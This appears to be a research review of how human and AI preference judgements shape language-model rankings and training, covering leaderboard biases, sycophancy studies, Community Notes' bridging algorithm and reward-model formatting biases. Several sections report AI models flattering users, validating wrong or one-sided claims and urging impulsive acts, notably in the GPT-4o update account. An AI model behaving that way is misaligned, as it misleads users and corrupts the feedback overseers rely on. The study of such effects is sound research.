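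Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE, whose ranking does not adjust for style. Its lead may partly reflect a preference for longer answers that raters of every age and party share. When Scale AI adjusted its SEAL Showdown leaderboard for length, the same model fell from first place to fourth. The Gemini models had written the longest answers on that leaderboard.

Petrova and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of automated benchmarks, and attribute the contrast to a gap between technical accuracy and human preference. That gap could come from affinity or from real conversational strengths that HELM doesn't measure.

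### Raters in PRISM and SEAL Showdown

Kirk and colleagues reduced the influence of length in PRISM by telling the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Participants rated up to four answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Longer answers still scored higher, although length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

Rankings in PRISM also depended on where people lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. These shifts look larger than HUMAINE's, but they are the most striking cases rather than averages. Kirk and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people produced very different rankings. PRISM recruited through Prolific too, so it shares some of HUMAINE's limits in representing the wider public.

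PRISM gives a clearer idea of what can go wrong when raters are unrepresentative. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. Choices by US men tended to satisfy the US population less than choices by a representative sample. Choices by white participants did slightly better for the population as a whole, but worse for everyone who wasn't white.

Scale AI's raters are users of its own chat application and are much younger than the public. Their median age is 31, 58.2% are between 18 and 34, and only 7.4% are 55 or over. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a college degree, but it counts current students in that group. About a third live in Asia and a quarter in North America.

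SEAL Showdown adjusts for length, formatting and loading time but not for who the raters are, while HUMAINE does the opposite. Adding census weights to SEAL Showdown would be difficult because it has so few older users. If people aged 55 and over made up 37% of the target population, each of their votes would have to count five times as much, which would also amplify any chance results among them. A single ranking model could include both style features and group adjustments, which would show whether older raters dislike Magistral's style or something else about its answers.

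Both companies have a commercial interest in this work. Prolific's *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you* offers customers preference data from raters they can select by demographics, a service that is worth more if demographics affect the results. Scale AI also supplies preference data to outside parties. It has promised not to share the votes behind its ranking, and to wait 60 days before sharing similar data. That promise makes it harder for developers to train on the test but also prevents outsiders from checking the ranking. Prolific has published HUMAINE's votes, which allowed Khalaf and colleagues to reanalyse them.

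## Raters who prefer answers that share their views

HUMAINE recorded which party its raters supported, but not whether the answers agreed with their opinions. A rater who votes for an answer because it takes their side shows a form of affinity. Comparisons between groups won't reveal this if people of every party like to be agreed with. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them more than it should.

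### Agreement in the HH-RLHF votes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the workers' choices:

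log-odds that A wins = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that the votes give to that feature.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, or 0.24 logits. Raters favored truthful answers, but matching the user's beliefs was also among the strongest predictors. It remained so when the researchers dropped a sixth of the data or left out another feature, though in some of these checks an authoritative tone had a larger effect.

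Two details of the method probably make agreement look more important than it was. The published effect combines two features, agreement with what the user stated and agreement with what the user implied, which gave it an advantage over features that counted only once. GPT-4 also had to judge agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and respecting a preference can make an answer better, as when someone asks for a vegetarian recipe.

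*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) analysed preferences in real conversations and also found that people favoured answers that supported their stance. People were less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo were.

### When the agreeing answer is correct

Users are often right, so a correct answer will often agree with them. Sharma and colleagues' regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. If the workers noticed some errors that GPT-4 missed, the regression could mistake their preference for accuracy for a preference for agreement.

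Factual questions with known answers can separate the two. Suppose raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that contradicts the user. Let *t* be the pull of a correct answer and *a* the pull of agreement, both in logits. Then

agreeing answer's advantage when the user is right = *a* + *t*

agreeing answer's advantage when the user is wrong = *a* − *t*

The average of the two results is *a*, and half the difference is *t*. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 70% of votes when the user is right and 45% when the user is wrong. Those are advantages of 0.85 and −0.20 logits, so *a* is about 0.32 and *t* is about 0.52. These raters usually choose the correction when the user is wrong, but they still clearly favor agreement.

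Sharma and colleagues tested cases where the user is wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them by difficulty, using the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" was among the easiest and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" among the hardest. For each misconception, a language model wrote 4,096 answers that agreed with the user, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

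The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these agreeing answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers also compared each agreeing answer with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The comparison favoured the agreeing answers, because the researchers had not put the corrections through the same selection.

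The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Their votes for false answers show that a well-written falsehood can persuade people, which is different from people rewarding an answer for sharing their views. To measure that preference for shared views, researchers would have to ask raters what they believe before showing them the answers.

Even that would not be enough for a rater who believes the misconception. Someone who thinks the sun looks yellow from space will also think the agreeing answer is correct, so *a* and *t* affect their vote in the same direction. Researchers could tell these raters the truth and ask them to vote again. Votes that the agreeing answer kept after the correction would be better evidence of affinity.

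### Valid and invalid claims in three datasets

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, applied the same distinction to existing votes from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, a dataset for studying diverse values with raters from five countries. They used an AI judge to decide whether each claim a user made was valid, and to grade each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly agrees).

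| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Both agreed equally | Winner agreed less | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, without equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

A win rate of 59% is a lead of about 60 points on Arena's scale. This isn't comparable to the effect of length in Arena's style control, though it is a larger number, because these win rates aren't adjusted for length, accuracy or the identity of the model. In most pairs in Arena and Community Alignment, the two answers didn't differ in how much they agreed with the rater, which limits the effect of agreement on the overall ranking.

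The next table shows how the preference varied with the kind of claim. Each figure is the percentage of winning answers that agreed with the rater more than the losing answer did, minus the percentage that agreed less.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
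| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fairly well, but not Arena, where the largest figure in the table is for invalid moral claims. Arena's voters judged answers to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's workers judged as if they had written the requests, so Arena's voters may have minded being told they were wrong more than HH-RLHF's workers did.

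The Arena figure is uncertain, though. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 examples, and a category near that minimum would have a 95% interval of roughly 13 points either way. Moral claims also have no answer key, so "invalid" reflects the AI judge's opinion. The judge's verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of human graders in 92% of 299 test cases, but those graders were three of the paper's authors.

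As the stakes of a conversation went from low to high, raters' preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This preference therefore seems to depend on who is voting and what they are asked to do, so an estimate from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

### Advice about personal conflicts

An experimenter can decide in advance which answers agree with the rater. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

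In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person who had posted one of four disputes to a Reddit forum where readers judge who is in the wrong. The readers had ruled against the poster in all four. Participants then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either approve or disapprove. Everyone then rated the quality of the answers on a seven-point scale.

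| Experiment | Participants | Extra quality points for agreeing answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Written disputes, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) |
| Written disputes, with a "human" or "AI" label | 801 | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) |
| Live chat about the participant's own conflict | 800 | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

Participants never compared two answers, but their ratings allow a rough estimate of pairwise preference. The interval for the live chat implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A rating of the agreeing chatbot would then be higher than a rating of the disagreeing one about 59% of the time.

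A warmer style made no significant difference to rated quality, so tone does not explain the result. In the second experiment, the label "human" raised ratings by 0.64 points. Agreement therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the supposed author, although the intervals overlap.

The agreeing answers in the written disputes were flawed as advice. They contradicted the forum's verdict and were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants nevertheless often described the agreeing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

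The forum's verdict is still a weaker standard than an answer key because it reflects the norms of Reddit users. In the live chats, no independent person judged who was at fault, and some participants may have deserved the chatbot's support.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the gap could come from participants marking down criticism rather than rewarding approval. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took "neutral" answers as approval. The distinction hardly matters for a ranking, since a model that criticises users would lose votes either way.

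### Where Democrats and Republicans agreed

Political answers can show how far people's own views distort their judgement. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to compare anonymised answers from pairs of models to 30 political questions and judge their slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people on 24 models.

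Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

This agreement limits how much of the perceived slant partisanship can explain. Suppose an answer leans left by *s*, and members of each party exaggerate slant against their own side by the same amount, *b*. Republicans will then see a left slant of *s* + *b* and Democrats one of *s* − *b*. Democrats will still see the answer as left-leaning only if *b* is smaller than *s*, so under this assumption the partisan part of the judgement must be smaller than the part the parties share. Both parties could still be wrong about where the centre is, and no answer key can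 settle that because most of the questions are about values.

Raters can also notice a slant without disliking it. A Democrat might recognise that an answer favours Democrats and vote for it for that reason. HUMAINE's results for political groups can't show how often this happens, because its raters mostly discussed subjects other than politics.

The researchers also instructed models to be neutral, which reduced the perceived left-leaning bias, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. Republicans may have liked the new answers because they were fairer or because they had moved closer to Republican views. Democrats' ratings would be more informative, since the answers had moved away from their views. If Democrats also preferred the neutral versions, partisan affinity could not explain their preference.

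### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Because of this behaviour, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt by 27 April, and it began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

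OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

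Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users. In such trials, it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users in the trial seemed to like it. If people's ratings favour agreement, a trial based on those ratings cannot show that training has made the model too agreeable.

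The case is weaker evidence of how much users' ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs signal.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when trials with users look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people come back, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received answers that agreed with them said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

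## Community Notes: separating viewpoint from helpfulness

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context to it. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters with opposing viewpoints find it helpful.

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

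Bridging means ranking items by their support across viewpoints. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simple version that ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. This requires known groups, such as HUMAINE's political groups. Community Notes infers contributors' viewpoints from their ratings instead of asking about their politics.

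### The model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model that X still uses at the core of the system. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. For rater *u* and note *n*,

predicted rating = μ + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* × *f_n*

Here μ is an overall average, and *i_u* is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful. *i_n* is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, each a single number that can be positive or negative. The predicted rating goes up if the two have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. In this report's terms, the last term represents affinity and *i_n* estimates quality.

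X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40. A note scoring −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful, and one scoring in between needs more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds that the note's viewpoint score must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean strongly to either side.

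### Two notes with the same average rating

Suppose 16 people rate two notes. Twelve have a viewpoint of +1 and four have a viewpoint of −1. The overall average, μ, is 0.2, and everyone's leniency is zero.

| Note | Average from the 12 raters at +1 | Average from the 4 raters at −1 | Average from all 16 | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
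| Liked moderately by both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 |

Fitting the one-sided note requires 0.2 + *i_n* + *f_n* = 1 and 0.2 + *i_n* − *f_n* = 0, so *i_n* is 0.30 and *f_n* is 0.50. X would show only the other note, although a simple average would give both the same score.

The model corrects for the uneven audience by estimating how a rater with a neutral viewpoint would rate the note. If eight people from each side had rated the one-sided note, its average would have been 0.5, but its helpfulness would still be 0.30. A note that all 16 people called "somewhat helpful" would also score 0.30, so the formula doesn't score mild agreement higher than an even split between "helpful" and "not helpful". X relies on the high threshold and the limit on a note's viewpoint to keep divisive notes off the site.

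### Learning viewpoints without party labels

Suppose Ana and Ben find notes 1 and 2 helpful and notes 3 and 4 unhelpful, while Carla and Dev think the opposite. All four people are equally lenient and every note has the same average rating, so leniency and helpfulness can't explain the pattern. The model can fit it by giving Ana, Ben and notes 1 and 2 positive viewpoint values, and Carla, Dev and notes 3 and 4 negative ones. With millions of ratings, a computer starts from rough values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the prediction errors.

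The model would fit equally well with every plus and minus sign swapped, so after it separates the two sides, researchers have to work out what each one stands for. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), negative values correspond to left-leaning raters on X and positive values to right-leaning ones. Community Notes places people along a line rather than sorting them into groups, as Blangiardo and Baio's Eurovision model did with countries.

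### How the penalties divide the credit

The computer minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

penalty = 0.15 × (μ² + *i_u*² + *i_n*²) + 0.03 × (*f_u*² + *f_n*²)

The model penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, which matters most when the ratings fit more than one explanation. Suppose everyone who has rated a note so far has a viewpoint of +1 and calls it helpful. If a helpful rating counts as 1 and the overall average is 0.2, helpfulness and viewpoint must together account for the other 0.8. Any split fits the ratings equally well, so the penalties the designers chose determine it. The total penalty is smallest with about 0.13 for helpfulness and 0.67 for viewpoint, so the note stays hidden. If the two penalties were equal, helpfulness and viewpoint would each get about 0.40, and the note would reach the threshold for helpfulness.

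Wojcik and colleagues chose a higher penalty on helpfulness than on viewpoint because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. Once people from both sides have rated a note, their ratings mostly determine how much of its support the model attributes to viewpoint and how much to helpfulness.

The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, as Li and Bakker point out. Suppose that the penalty has the same effect as adding ten ratings of zero, and that a note's ratings average 0.6 after the analyst subtracts the overall average, leniency and viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score would be 0.30 after 10 ratings and 0.48 after 40. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to have any chance of appearing, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer, according to Miller and colleagues.

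### The Birdwatch experiments

Before adopting this model, Birdwatch showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues compared the two approaches in a December 2021 survey of 7,387 Twitter users, who saw a misleading tweet either alone or with a note. Notes chosen by the old rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the new model. People in both parties also found the new model's notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

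The December survey probably overstates the model's performance, because the researchers had used that survey to choose among several algorithms. In a new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, notes with high scores from the model reduced agreement by 26%. This smaller effect may be a more accurate estimate, but the researchers had also lowered the score threshold to include notes that scored too low to be shown publicly. The April survey didn't test notes chosen by the old supermajority rule, so the evidence that bridging works better comes from the December survey.

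In live trials the researchers also ran on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who didn't. Because the trials compared notes with no notes, they show that the notes changed behaviour but not how much bridging contributed.

### Giving some raters more influence

After accounting for leniency and viewpoint, the standard model gives every rater equal influence on a note's helpfulness. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, multiply helpfulness by a number for each rater, ρ:

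predicted rating = μ + *i_u* + ρ_*u* × *i_n* + *f_u* × *f_n*

A rater has a high ρ if their ratings, adjusted for leniency and viewpoint, rise and fall with the notes' estimated helpfulness. Someone who votes at random or only by party has a low ρ. The median ρ is close to 1, while the lowest 1% of raters have less than half the standard influence.

The researchers used 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They took notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, estimated their helpfulness from a small part of those ratings, and compared these estimates with later ones. The new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

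Accuracy here means closeness to the same model's later estimate, so a model that settled quickly on the wrong answer would also score well. Goyal and colleagues therefore simulated ratings of notes whose true quality they knew. When 30% of the simulated raters ignored quality, the new model's error was 26% lower than the standard model's. But the simulation assumed that raters differ in the way the new model describes, so it can't show whether real raters do.

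Real ratings provide better evidence of this. The researchers split each person's ratings in half and estimated sensitivity to quality from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 among people with 20 to 50.

Rewarding people who track the consensus could also encourage conformity. In September 2022, Community Notes began tying contributors' privileges to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This fits their explanation that raters learned to anticipate the majority, but Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and changes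 in the site's users and topics could also have contributed.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more influence to people whose ratings the model predicts well, even if they often disagree with the majority. Goyal and colleagues considered a similar method and found that it gave the most weight to extreme partisans, because viewpoint alone predicts their ratings so well. Their own measure has almost no correlation with how extreme a rater is (−0.08). This measure still depends on the consensus, so an expert who spots an error that everyone else misses would gain influence only if other raters later agreed.

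### Agreement and truth

People on both sides can share a mistake, and one side can reject an accurate correction. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't guarantee accuracy and may fail to show good notes on the most divisive topics. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. This result is reassuring for that subject, but it can't show how many accurate notes stayed hidden because one side disliked them.

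A single viewpoint dimension can also miss other divisions among raters. Suppose a note about a border dispute pleases both left-wing and right-wing raters in one country and angers everyone in the other. If most raters come from the first country, the note could appear to have support across viewpoints when only that country's raters support it.

In the Birdwatch pilot, adding another dimension reduced prediction error by only about 4%. In Goyal and colleagues' much larger dataset, it reduced the standard model's error by about 13%, from 0.082 to 0.071. Raters' disagreements therefore don't all follow the main political divide.

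But extra dimensions require more data. With ten ratings per note, the two-dimensional model's estimates later changed more than the one-dimensional model's did. They changed slightly less only when notes had 160 ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) add in *Gaming Consensus* that extra dimensions might capture writing style, tone or humour, in which case the system would look for agreement across differences that have little to do with ideology.

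Consensus is also slow and rare. By January 2025 only 7.9% of notes had reached helpful status and 88.1% were undecided, although about 60% of individual ratings were "helpful". Delay matters because posts spread quickly. In research that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite, a note attached within 12 hours roughly halved reposts, while one attached after about 48 hours reduced them by less than 10%.

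Coordinated groups may also be able to fake agreement. In simulations based on real data, Selvam and colleagues found that a few coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other safeguards. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since added a protection based on their findings.

### Applying the model to votes between answers

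A version of this model for pairwise votes would be simpler. The overall average and the rater's leniency apply equally to both answers, so they cancel out:

log-odds that rater *u* prefers A to B = (*q_A* − *q_B*) + *v_u* × (*s_A* − *s_B*)

Here *q* is an answer's quality, *v* is the rater's position on the main line of disagreement, and *s* is the answer's position on it.

In the earlier example, where groups G and H had equal and opposite leanings, this equation recovers B's true lead. If the true leanings are instead +1 and −0.2, then leanings of +0.6 and −0.6 with two equally good answers fit the votes just as well. A penalty on large values would favour this false explanation because its numbers are smaller, so the penalty has much the same effect as assuming that the leanings cancel out.

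The main disagreement between voters in a chatbot arena might also have little to do with politics. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that Arena users were almost evenly divided over emoji, tables and links. With enough data, the pairwise model could detect such a division without being given the formatting of each response. It would still include in *q* any taste that nearly all raters share.

Bridging could also discount real differences in quality. If Polish speakers prefer a model because it writes better Polish, much of that preference would count as viewpoint in the equation, and the model would lose credit for serving them well. An analyst would need to compare raters with similar needs before treating their disagreement as affinity.

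The biggest obstacle is having too little data per person and per answer. Goyal and colleagues had about 109 ratings per person and 123 per note on average. Arena has one vote per prompt, compar:IA can't link votes to people, and HUMAINE has about one comparison per participant. An analyst can't learn people's viewpoints without repeated votes from each of them, and can't easily tell whether people with different viewpoints agree about an answer without several votes on it.

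One partial solution is to estimate quality and viewpoint for each language model instead of each answer, since the same model can appear in thousands of votes. This still requires a record of who cast each vote, and a single viewpoint estimate would not describe a model whose answers lean one way on taxes and the other way on crime. An arena could instead save a few hundred pairs of answers and show each pair to many returning voters. However, those voters would be judging answers to other people's prompts, which may change what they value.

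### AI writers on Community Notes

Community Notes now provides many ratings of AI-written text. AI systems have been able to submit notes since September 2025, but human contributors still decide which ones appear. In June 2026, an AI writer run by the Community Notes team wrote 52% of the notes that reached helpful status. It uses several models, including a version of Grok that the company trained further on Community Notes data.

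Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X labelled the AI notes as AI-written, so the comparison wasn't blind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes were rated about 0.10 higher than the human notes among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

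13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The AI notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, so the penalty lowered their scores more. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, by about 0.02. Raters also tended to describe them as more neutral and better sourced. AI can therefore write notes that many raters find helpful, but the comparison has no separate measure of accuracy.

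### Bridging as a training signal

Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using bridging to train language models in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note, then combine the predictions into a helpfulness score like *i_n* to use as the reward. Because the reward model predicts the missing ratings, the method would not need many people to rate every new output. But any errors in predicting a group's ratings would affect the reward.

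The researchers warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or bland ones that offend nobody. They suggest also rewarding notes that try new approaches, but this would not ensure accuracy, which would need a separate check.

Other researchers have tried parts of the idea on general preference data. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) presents a pairwise model closely resembling Goyal and colleagues'. The model estimates a shared ranking, how strongly each judge follows it, and how judges systematically depart from it. Such a model may be easier to use with AI judges, which can assess the same outputs as often as an analyst needs.

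*ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Treating agreement among them as a sign of a stronger preference raised a reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. The method also matched the standard model's final score with about 30% less data. However, it counts agreement among four people who share a taste as much as agreement among four who usually disagree, so it isn't bridging.

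Weighting raters by reliability can have a similar problem. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates both the true preference in each comparison and how often each person's choices match it. A rater can match the consensus by sharing the majority's affinity, so Goyal and colleagues adjust for viewpoint before measuring sensitivity to quality.

When the groups are known, a developer can reward a model according to the least satisfied group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared this rule with using the average, the maximum or weights that adapt during training. In ranking options as different groups would, adaptive weights gave the fairest results. The average match with the groups' preferences was 0.58, compared with 0.38 for a model trained on the whole population's preferences.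 Like Khalaf and colleagues' mixtures of models, this approach does not separate quality from affinity.

A developer may also want to preserve disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward functions so that the share favouring an answer roughly matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people want a brief answer and 40% want a detailed one, about 60% of the reward functions should favour brevity. Bridging would instead favour an answer both groups find acceptable, which makes more sense for a public note than for a private reply.

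## Reward models: removing style preferences from the training signal

Bridging requires repeated votes from identifiable raters, which most reward model training data lacks. Developers more often pick features they consider irrelevant, such as length or bold type, and try to stop them from raising an answer's score. Like Arena's analysts, they have to decide whether a feature is bias or part of quality. A mistake matters more in a reward model than on Arena, because its scores shape what a language model writes.

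### From a small leaning to a habit

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score *r*. They show it pairs of answers and adjust it to reduce

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_winner − *r*_loser))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score for each answer in place of a strength for each competitor. The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores one point higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss does not depend on why the rater chose the winner, so any feature that helps predict the choice can raise the score.

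Reward models learn the most obvious features first. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as the preferences. Very early in training, the reward model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one and 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Its accuracy on the second kind of pair rose slowly as training went on. The reward model's choices also correlated more strongly with length than the readers' votes did, so a reward model can prefer a style more strongly than the people it learns from.

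Training a language model on a reward model's scores can amplify the reward model's style preferences. Developers train the language model to maximise its average score minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

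Suppose bold text adds 0.2 logits to an answer's score regardless of its other content, and half of the original model's answers use it. The bold answer would then have a 55% chance of winning a single vote, and bold text would be worth at most 35 points in a ranking. But if β is 0.1, training all the way to the ideal solution would multiply the odds of using bold text by e², or about 7.4, so 88% of answers would have it, though real training may stop short of this.

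### Format preferences in people, judges and reward models

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2025) compared the formatting of winning and losing answers. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text, while 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers contained lists. The gaps were larger when GPT-4 judged answers for AlpacaEval, at 42.8% against 16.8% for bold text and 61.7% against 50.0% for lists. These gaps don't show how much judges favor formatting itself, since better models may also use more of it.

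A second test came closer to doing so for AI judges and reward models. For each format, the researchers took 200 answers that used it and removed only that format from a copy of each. The table shows how often the formatted version won, counting ties as half a win.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | "Sure, here is…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
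| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

Most of the reward models favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emoji and exclamation marks. Human raters did not take this test, so it can't show whether people share these preferences. For some requests, the version without a list may really be worse.

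A high win rate also measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong. If bold text added only 0.01 to every score, the bold version would win all 200 comparisons, but at β = 0.1 that bonus would barely change what a language model writes.

Removing some biases can strengthen others. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases, but not formatting biases. Its win rate for bold text is lower than FsfairX's, but its win rate for lists is 15.5 points higher.

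### A strong bias from 500 pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested how little biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with 71,600 pairs that contained no examples of the format and added pairs in which the formatted version won. Adding about 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Adding about 500, or 0.7%, raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding about 500 pairs raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

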